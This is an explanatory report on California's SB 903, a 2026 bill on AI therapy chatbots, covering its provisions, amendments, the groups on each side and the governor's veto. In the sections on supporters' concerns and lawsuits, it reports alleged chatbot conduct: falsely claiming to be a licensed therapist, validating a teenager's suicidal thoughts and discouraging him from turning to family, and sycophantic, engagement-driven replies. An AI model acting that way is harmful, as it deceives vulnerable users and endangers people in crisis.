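# Reactions of clinicians, AI developers and advocates to California SB 903

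## What SB 903 proposed and who took sides

California Senate Bill 903 (SB 903) was a 2026 bill to stop companies from offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots and to limit how clinicians and health care companies use artificial intelligence in mental health care. State Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat from San Diego, wrote it. Only one legislator voted against it on the floor of either house. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026, mainly because he considered it too broad.

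Padilla was responding to a fast-growing market for AI therapy products. His office noted in *Senator Padilla Introduces Protections from Dangerous AI Therapy Products* that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. It listed Therabot, Wysa, TherapyAI, TherapistGPT and Abby as products that companies had begun to offer as "AI therapists". AI mental health apps like these are built and marketed for mental health support, but many people also take their troubles to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which aren't sold for that purpose. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has reported that about 1.2 million users a week share thoughts of suicide on it, according to *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice* by the California newsroom CalMatters.

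The model came from Illinois, which in August 2025 became the first state to prohibit AI therapy. Padilla kept the Illinois title too, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The final text, which appears with all the earlier versions in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026), an entry in a database of state legislation, came down to nine rules:

- No person or company could advertise or purport to offer psychotherapy through a companion chatbot, or claim that such a chatbot is a therapist.
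- Anyone providing psychotherapy could use AI only for administrative support and supplementary support, apart from the uses that the clinician review rule allowed.
- Under that rule, a licensed professional had to review and approve any use of AI to make therapeutic decisions, to generate recommendations, assessment results, diagnoses or treatment plans, to detect emotions or mental states, to perform triage or screening, or to communicate with patients therapeutically.
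- AI could communicate with patients therapeutically without that review if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved or cleared the tool for that use and the tool complied with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law.
- Nobody could use AI to record or transcribe a session without telling the patient and getting consent, and a patient who refused kept every right to care.
- Clinicians answered for their own use of AI and that of the people they supervised, while employers answered for deploying lawfully any AI they required or authorized.
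- AI in patient records had to meet the state's medical confidentiality law, and companies could not share, sell, store or train models on psychotherapy data in ways that other laws forbid.
- The state's health licensing boards would enforce the act, and the director of the Department of Consumer Affairs would pick the board where jurisdiction was unclear.
- The act did not apply to religious counseling, peer support, public self-help materials, AI used only for training or simulation, or research by academic and nonprofit institutions that follows federal or international research rules.

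### The terms the bill defined

California law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that talks in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes bots that only do customer service. Because it depends on what a system can do rather than how it is marketed, a general-purpose chatbot could arguably meet it as easily as an app built for companionship.

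The bill defines psychotherapy services broadly, as those that diagnose or treat a mental health or substance use disorder. In the spring, the state Medical Board noted that a slightly longer version of the definition would include prescribing medication, according to the Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *SB 903* (2026). The board suggested a definition closer to the American Psychological Association's, based on communication between a trained professional and a patient. Padilla did not adopt it, and the breadth of the term later became one of Newsom's objections.

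The bill uses "psychotherapeutic communication" to mean exchanges that form part of treatment. They must take place in a clinical or professional setting and be intended to diagnose or treat a disorder "or concern". The term covers therapeutic strategies and work on a treatment plan, but not general wellness education. Until June, it also covered offering emotional support, reassurance or empathy to someone in distress, which would have included much of what a supportive chatbot does inside a clinic's app.

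Three more terms describe tasks AI might do around the treatment itself. Administrative support means tasks such as scheduling, reminders and billing. Supplementary support means tasks such as drafting progress notes, tracking a patient's progress and finding referrals, with the clinician still responsible for every clinical decision. Triage or screening means assessing a person's symptoms to decide how urgently they need psychotherapy, and what kind and level, such as judging that a new caller should see someone this week.

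The definition of a licensed professional has 18 entries, including psychiatrists, psychologists, clinical social workers, marriage and family therapists, professional clinical counselors, school psychologists, certain psychiatric nurses, supervised trainees and social work interns. The January text also named registered and certified alcohol and drug counselors, but later versions did not. Consent must be explicit, informed, voluntary and revocable. A patient can give it aloud or in writing as long as the record shows it, but accepting broad terms of use does not count.

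### The law already in force

SB 903 would have added to two chatbot laws that California passed in 2025 and to much older rules against practicing or advertising therapy without a license.

AB 489, by Assembly Member Mia Bonta, took effect on January 1, 2026. California already restricted the titles, letters and phrases that suggest a person holds a health care license. AB 489 applies those restrictions to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the protected terms, either in its advertising or in how it works. It also forbids wording that implies a licensed person provides the system's care, advice, reports or assessments. The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) explains that each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation. The relevant licensing board can seek a court injunction.

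AB 489 addresses misrepresentation, but it leaves less clear whether a company may sell treatment by a chatbot that is openly identified as software. CalMatters described a chatbot character named "Psychologist" that is presented as having expertise in "empathy" and "active listening", while smaller type warns that it is AI and that users should treat its words as fiction. AB 489 may well cover the name, but it is harder to tell whether it covers the counseling. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903* (2026) reported concerns that many mental health chatbots were still operating in a legal gray area.

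Padilla's own SB 243 governs how companion chatbots behave. Operators must have a protocol for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, and must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI, remind them of it periodically, suggest breaks, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. People harmed by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026). These duties don't stop an operator from offering the chatbot as therapy, provided the operator stays within AB 489. SB 903 was meant to close that gap and took its definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243.

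### From introduction to veto

Padilla introduced the bill on January 21, 2026. The dates and votes below come from LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), a legislative tracking record.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| January 21 | Introduction in the Senate | – |
| April 13 | Senate Business, Professions and Economic Development Committee | 11–0 |
| April 20 | Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
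| May 14 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 7–0 |
| May 19 | Senate floor | 39–0 |
| June 16 | Assembly Business and Professions Committee | 17–0 |
| July 1 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 14–1 |
| August 13 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 13–0 |
| August 30 | Assembly floor | 74–1 |
| August 31 | Senate agreement to the Assembly's changes | 40–0 |
| September 9 | Delivery to the governor | – |
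| September 30 | Veto | – |

Amendments mostly softened the bill. Those of April 7 removed civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and gave enforcement to the licensing boards, but also extended the bill to triage and screening. On June 8, Padilla narrowed the central ban from any psychotherapy not conducted by a licensed professional to companion chatbots. The July 2 amendments allowed AI to do several things the bill had banned outright, provided a clinician approved. The August 21 amendments allowed automated questionnaires and scheduling, and protected clinicians from discipline for faults in tools their employers require them to use.

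The bill's most divided vote, 55 to 17, also took place on August 21, but it was on suspending an Assembly rule and may have had little to do with chatbots.

The Assembly's final vote was 74 to 1, according to the official roll call, with Assembly Member DeMaio opposed and four members not voting. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla gave the vote as 71 to 4 in *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*. Both counts total 75, so one possible explanation for the difference is that three members switched to yes after the first tally.

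By August 6, 2026, SB 903 was in its seventh month. It had passed the Senate and two Assembly committees, and legislators had amended it three times. The CalMatters story behind much of the August coverage correctly reported that the bill was waiting for a vote in the Assembly's fiscal committee. Retellings were less precise, and readers who first learned of the bill from this coverage could easily have thought it was new. That day, Jacqueline So (2026), citing the Associated Press, wrote in *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* that California "has proposed" the bill, though her article also gives the January date.

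Both articles also said, incorrectly, that providers would need a patient's consent to use AI for triage. The bill required consent only for recording or transcribing a triage conversation; the triage itself needed a clinician's approval. The mistake probably comes from the official digest at the head of the bill, which has the same wording.

### Who registered a position

In California, an outside organization can co-sponsor a bill by helping to propose it and campaigning for it. (Legislators who sign on are coauthors, and SB 903 had four, all Democrats.) The California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists and the California Psychological Association, both professional associations, co-sponsored SB 903 with the National Union of Healthcare Workers and the California Behavioral Health Association, whose member agencies employ behavioral health workers. The union was missing from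 Padilla's January announcement but had joined by April. Some legislative documents list the California Board of Psychology, a state regulator, instead of the psychological association. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 903* (2026) names the association on its first page but the board in its list of supporters. Padilla's office consistently named the association.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published the positions on file for its July 1 hearing. After removing a duplicate entry, 16 organizations stood behind the co-sponsors:

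- Professional groups: the state associations of school counselors and school psychologists, and the California Consortium of Addiction Programs and Professionals.
- The public mental health system: the County Behavioral Health Directors Association, the California Coalition for Behavioral Health, and the association of local behavioral health boards and commissions.
- Labor: the California Federation of Labor Unions, and Engineers and Scientists of California Local 20.
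- Patient, family and community advocates: Mental Health America of California, the Alliance for Children's Rights, the California State PTA, the California Pan-Ethnic Health Network and Power California Action.
- Privacy and technology watchdogs: Oakland Privacy and TechEquity Action.
- A regulator: the Osteopathic Medical Board of California.

Other regulators were less united. Other lists include the Board of Psychology and the Board of Registered Nursing as supporters. The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses most of the state's counselors and therapists, voted in May to support the bill if Padilla amended it. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) recorded a neutral position in August.

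Seven organizations, again counting each once, were on the other side: TechNet, which represents technology companies; the California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber; the California Hospital Association; the California Medical Association; ATA Action, a telehealth trade group; and two telehealth companies, Teladoc Health and TimelyCare. All seven had registered as "oppose unless amended", a formal position meaning that an organization will fight a bill unless it is changed in specified ways. No organization on the July list opposed SB 903 outright. The group had grown from four in mid-April to six a week later, when the hospital and medical associations joined, and TimelyCare joined after May.

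By October 1 the Senate's tally, which CalMatters reproduces, listed 52 supporters and the same seven opponents. Many of the supporters were local treatment agencies that had already backed the bill in the Senate, and the new ones included the union SEIU California, the Steinberg Institute and several regional labor councils. The Senate listed the opponents simply under "Opposition", but this is weak evidence that any of them had hardened their position. In May it had used the same heading for the hospital and medical associations, whose April letter explicitly took an "oppose unless amended" position, and as late as August the Medical Board of California still marked all seven as "unless amended".

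No maker of a consumer therapy chatbot, including those whose products Padilla's office named in January, appears on any of these lists, for or against. OpenAI and Character.AI, whose chatbots figure in the lawsuits that legislative staff cited, are also missing. Some of these companies may have left the lobbying to trade groups such as TechNet. The families who brought those lawsuits are absent because the lists cover only organizations.

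## The ban on offering therapy through companion chatbots

The central ban is two sentences long in the final text, which the legislative tracking service GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 903* (2026). The first sentence forbids any individual, corporation or entity to "advertise or otherwise purport to offer psychotherapy services" delivered through companion chatbots. The second includes in the ban any claim that a companion chatbot is a therapist or provides therapy.

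To apply the ban, a board would have had to find that the product was a companion chatbot, that the company was offering psychotherapy services provided through it, and that someone was advertising those services or otherwise holding them out to the public. How well the chatbot worked and whether anyone was harmed would not have mattered. Going by the wording, supervision by a clinician would not have mattered either. The FDA exemption applies to the clinician review rule, not to this ban.

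### How the January rule narrowed

Padilla first proposed a much wider ban. The January text barred anyone from providing, advertising or otherwise offering therapy or psychotherapy to the public in California unless a licensed professional conducted it. It mentioned internet-based AI but would also have covered unlicensed human counselors. The April 7 amendments dropped the separate word "therapy" and kept the rest. Staff of the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee described the ban as the part of the bill aimed at anyone providing "therapy" with no trained professional involved.

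The June 8 amendments replaced the earlier provision with the rule about companion chatbots, which no longer covered unlicensed practice by humans. The new rule also dropped the verb "provide", so it covered advertising therapy and purporting to offer it, but not giving it. The June text didn't define a companion chatbot. Padilla added the definition from SB 243 in July, as part of amendments he agreed on with the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

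The July amendments partly restored the verb that the bill had lost. Committee staff had noticed that the bill defined "use of artificial intelligence" as support tasks and then restricted only that use, which implied that a company could hand psychotherapy over to AI entirely. The new text lets anyone who "provides or facilitates" psychotherapy services use AI only for administrative and supplementary support, except as the clinician review rule allows. A company that ran a therapy chatbot without advertising it as therapy might have broken this rule, but a board would first have had to show that the company was providing psychotherapy.

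Some descriptions of the bill still reflected an earlier, broader version of its text. In a letter that the committee printed for its July 1 hearing, the psychologists' and family therapists' associations wrote that the bill stopped anyone from providing psychotherapy unless a licensed professional conducted it. Padilla described the bill in much the same way in his own statement for the hearing. The Senate's floor analysts still summarized it that way after the veto, in a document that CalMatters reproduces. Some supporters may well have thought they were backing a broader ban than the one that reached Newsom.

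### Self-help, peer support and religious counseling

The act excluded three kinds of help that people commonly get without seeing a clinician:

- Self-help materials and educational resources, if they are available to the public and do not purport to offer psychotherapy.
- Peer support, which means encouragement, understanding and guidance, without clinical intervention, from people who have lived with a mental health condition or recovered from a substance use disorder.
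- Religious counseling by clergy, pastoral counselors or other religious leaders acting within their religious duties, if it is explicitly faith based and nobody represents it as clinical care.

The exclusions for peers and clergy mattered most under the January rule, which might otherwise have covered a recovery mentor or a parish priest. They mattered little once the ban covered only chatbots, because both exclusions depend on a human giving the help. An app posing as a pastor or a fellow survivor of depression could not easily have qualified, since it has no religious office or lived experience.

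The self-help exclusion is more useful to a software company. A chatbot that teaches breathing exercises, or explains how to question a negative thought, could plausibly count as an educational resource. But the exclusion no longer applies once the company purports to offer psychotherapy, which is also when the ban begins to apply. The exclusion therefore reassures makers of wellness apps but protects little that the ban would otherwise cover.

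### Why supporters considered chatbot therapy unsafe

The California Psychological Association and the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists made the fullest case for the ban in a joint letter, which committees in both houses quoted. They argued that AI tools work from statistical patterns in data and therefore "cannot reliably identify or respond to crises" or catch the subtle cues that experienced clinicians learn to detect. Senator Steve Padilla's office gave tone and eye contact as examples of such cues.

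A system that works from statistical patterns might still recognize a crisis, and only trials and audits can show how often chatbots do. Human therapists who treat people by text message can't see their eyes either. But the worry extends to more carefully designed products. Staff of the Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development thought that scripted apps assessed by licensed professionals were unlikely to produce anything dangerous, but warned that mental health apps are "not designed to always recognize a crisis" and should only supplement other care.

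Joy Alafia, who heads the family therapists' association, also objected that chatbots are too agreeable. After the bill passed, she warned that the technology can "exacerbate psychotic episodes, or simply provide validation" where a client needs therapeutic guidance. Part of a therapist's job is to question a client's beliefs, such as a belief that their whole family is plotting against them. A chatbot that flatters its users may agree instead. The Assembly privacy committee's staff similarly wrote that many chatbots show "sycophantic tendencies" and try to keep people engaged regardless of any distress they express.

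Many clinicians beyond Alafia's own association seem to share this fear. The same staff cited a survey of psychiatrists and counselors, reported by NBC New York, in which over 90 percent feared that companion chatbots would increase social withdrawal, interrupt healthy grieving and worsen delusions or self-harm among people in crisis. Half of the psychiatrists and over 70 percent of the counselors worried that AI in their field would make mental health worse overall, while fewer than a quarter thought AI might improve it. The survey measured clinicians' expectations, which are weak evidence of what actually happens to patients.

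The co-sponsors' argument about accountability is stronger, because it would hold even if chatbots became better than therapists at spotting a crisis. The two associations wrote in April that AI tools can't be legally or ethically accountable in the way a clinician is, with duties of confidentiality, professional ethics and care. A patient whose therapist breaks those duties can complain to a licensing board, which can revoke the therapist's license, but a chatbot has no license to revoke. It's less obvious that this lack of accountability calls for a ban, since a state could instead certify the products or put legal duties on the companies, as SB 243 does when users express suicidal thoughts.

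Le Ondra Clark Harvey, chief executive of the California Behavioral Health Association, told CalMatters that the difference between a clinician and a machine "is not technical. It can be life altering." She didn't oppose the technology in general, and when the bill passed, she praised it for balancing consumer protection with wider access to tools that complement trained professionals, thousands of whom work for her association's members.

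Alafia's May statement comes closest to describing what the ban would have done. She said in *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, that the bill was meant to keep vulnerable people from "being misled into believing AI chatbots are qualified mental health providers". The ban governs what companies claim. Missed cues and flattery are faults in how a chatbot behaves, and a company could have complied by removing the word "therapist" from its advertising without changing the chatbot. The supporters' best reply is probably that the label is itself harmful, because someone who believes they already have a therapist may stop looking for one.

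### Maria Raine's testimony and the lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, died by suicide in 2025 after discussing his suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT. In April 2026, his mother, Maria Raine, a social worker, went to the state capitol to ask for stricter rules on companion chatbots, Kate Wolffe reported in the Sacramento Bee article *She says ChatGPT is responsible for her son's death*. Raine told a news conference that she was "mortified as a mother and as a therapist" that the chatbot had known of her son's intentions and "no alarm bells went off". She told the Senate privacy committee that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide to Adam almost 1,300 times, about six times as often as he had. The family believes he would not have become suicidal without ChatGPT.

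It isn't completely clear that she was speaking about SB 903. Wolffe connects the visit to two other bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023, which would have required companies to make chatbots safer for children. Citizen Portal's *Sen. Padilla's bill would require a licensed clinician in the loop* (2026) places her testimony in the discussion of SB 903 and reports that she introduced herself as a licensed clinical social worker, but it is an AI-generated summary of the committee's April 20 hearing and gets several names wrong, including Padilla's. She may have spoken on more than one bill.

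Maria and Matthew Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to their complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in 2024 and came to rely on it for emotional support. They allege that OpenAI designed the chatbot to "assume best intentions", and that this overrode its safety protocol when a user expressed a desire to self-harm. According to the Assembly privacy committee's summary, they also allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. The case was still in San Francisco Superior Court when Wolffe wrote in April.

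The same committee described two suits against Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a Florida teenager who died by suicide in 2024, alleged that a chatbot had falsely claimed to be a therapist licensed since 1999. In the other suit, the parents of a Texas boy with autism alleged that he became violent toward them and lost 20 pounds while using the service. They said that when he asked one of his companions, a fictional psychologist, about the conflict at home, it suggested that his childhood had been stolen from him. The committee's staff presented these as allegations too and reported no outcome in either case.

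The ban fits the allegations against Character.AI much better than the Raines' allegations against OpenAI. A chatbot that claims to be a licensed therapist is close to what Padilla was trying to prohibit, although AB 489 now also forbids that claim. The Raines fault the design of ChatGPT, and neither Wolffe nor the committee mentions any claim that OpenAI sold it to their son as therapy. So the most affecting testimony connected with SB 903 was about a product that the advertising ban would probably not have covered. SB 243's rules on suicidal users and the two children's bills are closer to what the family says went wrong.

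### Advocates for patients, children and privacy

Therapists compete with therapy chatbots for clients, but groups without that interest also supported the bill. Committee staff listed the Alliance for Children's Rights, the California State PTA and Oakland Privacy as supporters by the first hearing in April, and Mental Health America of California by July, without quoting their reasons. The Senate business committee's analysis did quote the Children's Institute, which provides services to children and families, as saying that mental health treatment "must remain under the care of qualified professionals".

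A group of social work students started a petition, *Californians, Create Safeguards Against Chatbot Therapists! SB 903*. They wanted an enforced ban on misleading advertising of "AI therapists" that work without a licensed clinician's oversight. The petition seems to have stayed small, with a count of 39 on its page. As future clinicians, the students have a professional interest in the issue, but they wrote mainly about future clients. They argued that provider shortages push people toward chatbots that lack clinical judgment, ethical responsibility and human understanding.

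Opponents cited the same shortage as a reason not to pass the bill. Robert Boykin of TechNet told CalMatters that every county in California is short of behavioral health workers, and argued against restricting tools that help patients reach care. Someone who can't find or afford a therapist may have no realistic alternative to a chatbot. The Assembly privacy committee's staff acknowledged that chatbots appeal to such people, citing a study in which nearly half of respondents with mental health challenges had used one for psychological support, and most had found it helpful. But no patient organization registered against the bill, and Boykin's complaint was about intake and screening in clinics. In the opposing letters that legislative staff quoted, no one defended selling a chatbot to the public as a therapist.

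### Whether licensing law already forbade it

The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association came closest to challenging the ban itself, calling it unnecessary. In a joint letter to the Assembly privacy committee, they wrote that they understood the section containing the ban as an attempt to prohibit psychotherapy by AI, but "that practice is already prohibited" by licensing and scope-of-practice laws. They said a second prohibition would likely duplicate the first and could have unintended consequences for the licensing laws.

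California law gave them considerable support. Anyone who treats a mental condition without a medical license, or advertises that they do, faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in county jail, or both. Separate statutes reserve psychology, clinical counseling, clinical social work and marriage and family therapy for license holders. The state also forbids false or misleading advertising claims, including those presented as based on clinical evidence. In January 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta advised that only humans can be licensed to practice medicine and that no one may legally delegate the practice to AI.

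The reply was that these laws were written for people. The American Psychological Association wrote to the Federal Trade Commission in December 2024 that chatbots may be escaping the licensing laws because they aren't human. It saw "a compelling legal argument" that the same prohibitions ought to apply to them, which suggests it wasn't sure that they already did. The Senate privacy committee's staff accepted that AB 489 had made it "crystal clear" that the ban on falsely implying a license covers AI, but they described SB 903 as taking the law further. In August, Assembly staff still wrote that nobody could be certain whether the title laws were enforceable against AI programs or their developers. That worry looks out of date, at least for titles, because the same staff went on to explain that AB 489 had dealt with it.

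AB 489 does not address the practice of therapy by a chatbot that its maker openly calls software. The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences reported receiving only a few complaints about AI in therapy over the past year. The three it described were all about therapists: one had used AI to write notes against a client's wishes, one had accidentally pasted a client's identifying details into an AI tool, and one had let AI guide a session. None involved a company selling a chatbot. One board's complaints are weak evidence, but they fit the supporters' view that existing law, whatever it forbids, had done little about therapy chatbots.

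The objection was also strongest against the early versions, because a rule that only licensed professionals may provide psychotherapy largely restates the licensing laws. The narrowed version was more specific, naming companion chatbots and covering companies as well as individuals. But it created a different overlap, because a company that claims its chatbot is a therapist will usually be breaking AB 489 already. SB 903 would mostly have extended the law to companies that avoid suggesting any license is involved but still sell their chatbots as "AI therapy".

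### How far the ban reached

The ban would have been easier to apply to some products than to others. Padilla's office repeatedly named one called "Abby-Your AI Therapist", and a companion chatbot sold under that name makes the forbidden claim explicitly.

CalMatters described a Character.AI persona called "Psychologist" that has a list of therapist's skills and a fiction warning in smaller type. It is almost certainly a companion chatbot, but it is harder to say whether anyone purports to offer psychotherapy through it. The name and the listed skills are evidence that someone does, the warning is evidence against it, and the bill has no rule about disclaimers. Character.AI could argue that a psychologist in a story treats nobody, just as an actor playing a doctor doesn't practice medicine. A board could answer that people in distress notice the name before the small print, and that the conversation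 itself may undermine the warning. The fiction defense looks much weaker if the character tells a troubled teenager that it has been a licensed therapist for decades, as Setzer's mother alleged one chatbot did.

The ban would probably have covered the persona, but the disclaimer gives the company a credible argument that it didn't. There would also have been a dispute over who was making the offer. If a user had written the character, the company could have argued that the offer was the user's, and a board would have had to show that the company was also offering the service by hosting and promoting the character. Renaming the character "Good Listener" would have removed most of the problem, even if its replies stayed the same.

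The ban doesn't apply to a general-purpose chatbot whose maker has not advertised psychotherapy or purported to offer it, though the chatbot may well meet the definition of a companion chatbot. This holds even if a user describes weeks of panic attacks, the chatbot replies with sympathy and a few techniques that a cognitive behavioral therapist might teach, and the exchange feels like therapy to the user.

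The ban could apply differently if the chatbot itself told the user "I can be your therapist". The final text prohibits an individual, corporation or entity from making such a claim, but the Assembly privacy committee's staff described the prohibited claim in the June version as one made by the chatbot. If a chatbot's words count as its maker's, a single such reply could break the rule, and companies would have had to train their chatbots never to accept the role. Otherwise, the rule would apply only to how companies market their chatbots.

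Newsom nevertheless wrote in his veto message that the bill defined psychotherapy services so broadly that it would cover general-purpose AI systems. The advertising ban gives little support for that reading. There is more support in the separate rule for anyone who "provides or facilitates" psychotherapy services, which applies regardless of advertising. A company could still reply that it does not provide a general-purpose chatbot "to diagnose or treat" anyone.

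If the ban's scope was a problem, it was more likely too narrow than too broad. The co-sponsors worried that chatbots would miss crises and validate users too easily, and those worries apply equally to chatbots that nobody markets as therapy.

### Enforcement against a company with no license

Under the January bill, the Department of Consumer Affairs, which houses the state's licensing boards, could investigate actual or suspected violations and impose civil penalties, whether or not the offender held a license. The law firm Reed Smith's *California lawmakers target AI mental health services with new bill* (2026) put these penalties at up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the degree of harm and the circumstances.

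The April amendments removed the penalties and gave enforcement to the licensing boards. The hospital and medical associations welcomed the change, understandably, since their members already answer to those boards. But it made the ban much weaker against technology companies, because a board's main power over a therapist is to suspend or revoke a license, and chatbot companies don't have one.

That left the courts, where a board could seek an injunction or restraining order that would force the company to stop and carry penalties if it disobeyed. The bill also preserved any other remedy the boards already had. The Board of Behavioral Sciences can issue citations with fines of up to $5,000 for unlicensed practice, and boards can order an unlicensed advertiser to stop and to disconnect the telephone number in the advertisement. But to use those powers, a board must show that the company practiced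 a licensed profession, or advertised that profession's services, without a license, and the ban was supposed to make that showing unnecessary. Unlike SB 243, SB 903 did not give injured users their own right to sue.

It was also unclear for months which board would enforce the ban. A chatbot that offers "therapy" without claiming to be a psychologist, counselor or psychiatrist doesn't clearly fall under any of them. The Board of Behavioral Sciences raised this with Padilla's office in May, and its August analysis still listed the Medical Board, the Board of Psychology, the Board of Registered Nursing and itself as candidates. The August 21 amendments settled this by letting the director of the Department of Consumer Affairs choose the board.

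Funding enforcement was another difficulty. The Board of Behavioral Sciences expected about 150 more complaints a year about its own licensees and asked for a half-time analyst to handle them, but it couldn't estimate the cost of pursuing employers or chatbot companies. The Medical Board thought it could absorb the cost of extra complaints, but perhaps not the cost of seeking an injunction, the only remedy the bill specified against an unlicensed company.

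## AI that talks directly to patients, and what app makers said

SB 903 had a separate rule for clinics that gave patients a chatbot to talk to between appointments, which the advertising ban would not have stopped as long as nobody offered the chatbot as therapy. In the final text, which CalMatters reproduces, nobody providing psychotherapy could let AI "directly interact with patients or clients in any form of psychotherapeutic communication" without a licensed professional's review and approval. The only exception was for AI covered by the FDA exemption.

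California already had a milder rule on AI messages to patients, a 2024 law called AB 3030. It requires a clinic or doctor's office that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters to tell them so and explain how to reach a human. The office can skip the notice if a licensed provider reads and reviews the message. SB 903 would have made that review mandatory for messages that form part of psychotherapy, except where the FDA exemption applied.

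### How the rule changed

The rule was in every version of the bill, but Padilla rewrote its exceptions three times.

| Version | Whom the rule bound | What allowed AI to talk to patients therapeutically |
|---|---|---|
| January 21 | Licensed professionals | FDA approval and HIPAA compliance |
| April 7 | Anyone providing psychotherapy or triage | Consistency with FDA guidance on low-risk wellness products or clinical support software, and HIPAA compliance |
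| June 8 | The same | FDA approval for that use and HIPAA compliance, or a separate blanket exemption for federally authorized tools |
| July 2 and after | The same | A licensed professional's review and approval, or FDA approval or clearance for that use and HIPAA compliance |

Reed Smith advised its clients that the January rule let professionals use AI for therapeutic communication only through an FDA-approved, HIPAA-compliant product. Because the bill still counted reassurance and empathy as therapeutic communication, a clinic's chatbot that comforted a patient after a bad day would have needed FDA approval.

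The April version was much looser about which tools could qualify. Its exception relied on the FDA's guidance on general wellness, which covers products that encourage things like relaxation or better sleep without claiming to treat an illness. The FDA mostly leaves these products alone, and a company could have judged for itself whether its product fit. But the exception was awkward to apply, because the rule was about communication meant to treat or address a mental health concern. An app for everyday stress might have met both descriptions, but an app for depression almost certainly could not have.

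In June, Padilla restored the FDA approval requirement and narrowed the kind of conversation that needed it. He removed reflecting a client's feelings, offering reassurance and giving behavioral feedback from the list of examples. He also added a second FDA exemption for any AI tool that the FDA, or another federal agency responsible for approving health care AI, had cleared, authorized or approved, provided people used it as intended. Such a tool would have been exempt from the whole act, including the advertising ban and the consent rule for recordings. The Assembly privacy committee's staff pointed out that this blanket exemption "swallows the specific exemption" for chatbots that talk to patients, and Padilla agreed to delete it.

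The same July amendments put all the restricted uses under clinician review and added "or cleared" to the remaining FDA exemption. Until then, a therapist could not authorize a therapeutic chatbot that lacked FDA approval, however carefully they had checked it. For most products, these changes probably loosened the rule far more than losing the blanket exemption tightened it.

But another section of the July text, read strictly, cancelled the FDA exemption. It allowed AI "only" for administrative and supplementary support, and the bill defined both as excluding psychotherapeutic communication. The August 21 amendments fixed this by making the section subject to the clinician review rule. They also made clear that AI doesn't need a clinician's approval before suggesting that someone who describes serious mental health concerns talk to a licensed professional.

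Some official summaries described outdated versions of the bill. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis for August 5 still described therapeutic communication by AI as forbidden without FDA approval, omitting the clinician's power to approve it. On October 2, the Senate's floor analysts still tied the exemption to the wellness guidance, nearly four months after Padilla had dropped that link. A company that relied on either document would have misjudged which products it could use.

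### What a clinician would have had to approve

The bill did not define "review and approval", so the requirement could apply to live conversations in two ways. If a clinician had to approve each reply before the patient saw it, AI could draft messages but could hardly hold a live conversation, especially at night. If a clinician could approve the tool for a patient in advance, as a physiotherapist assigns exercises, the chatbot could then run on its own.

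The wording partly supports each reading. The August amendments list tasks for which "the use of artificial intelligence" doesn't require "prior review and approval", which suggests that for other tasks a clinician would approve the use as a whole beforehand. But in the main rule, the same phrase also applies to diagnoses and treatment plans, where it surely means reading each one. The licensing boards could have settled the question by regulation.

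The answer would have mattered most for generative chatbots. A clinician can read the whole script of an app that picks from prepared replies, but a generative chatbot composes a new answer each time, so nobody can read all its replies in advance. The Senate privacy committee's staff quoted a study of clinicians' views by Lyndsey Hipgrave and colleagues, who identified this unpredictability as a source of inappropriate or harmful replies. A cautious therapist might therefore have approved a scripted tool and refused a generative one, even if the generative one was more helpful on average.

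The rule also applied only to psychotherapeutic communication in a "clinical or professional setting". A therapist who assigns a chatbot to a patient with panic disorder is probably using it in such a setting, even if the patient practices at home, but someone who downloads the same app and never sees a clinician probably isn't. The app's maker might still have been accountable under the broader rule for anyone who "provides or facilitates" psychotherapy, but the direct-communication rule had the greatest effect on chatbots that a clinician was already supervising.

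### The FDA route and Woebot's closure

The FDA regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness. To get clearance, a company usually must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Approval is mainly for the riskiest devices and requires stronger proof of safety and effectiveness. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can instead go through the De Novo process, in which the FDA creates a new category for it.

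A chatbot built on a large language model might well have needed FDA authorization through the De Novo process, and it isn't certain that SB 903 would have recognized that authorization. The final exemption covered tools that the FDA had "approved or cleared", while the blanket exemption that Padilla deleted had also included "authorized". A licensing board would probably have accepted a De Novo authorization, since nothing suggests that Padilla meant to exclude one. Still, a company about to spend years on an application would have wanted a clearer bill. The FDA's permission also had to be "for that use", so a company with a cleared insomnia program could not have relied on that clearance to treat depression.

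FDA permission would not have lifted the advertising ban either. If the FDA had cleared a chatbot to treat depression, and it also met the definition of a companion chatbot, a clinic could have let it treat patients without a clinician's approval, but its maker could not have advertised it as psychotherapy. This mismatch may well have been an accident, because the blanket exemption would have lifted both restrictions.

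The exemption did little for products without FDA permission, and the best-known apps don't seem to have had it. The Senate's floor analysts described Wysa and Woebot as unregulated platforms that make no medical claims. The Assembly privacy committee's staff discussed both apps and the need for FDA regulation, but named no chatbot that would have qualified for the exemption.

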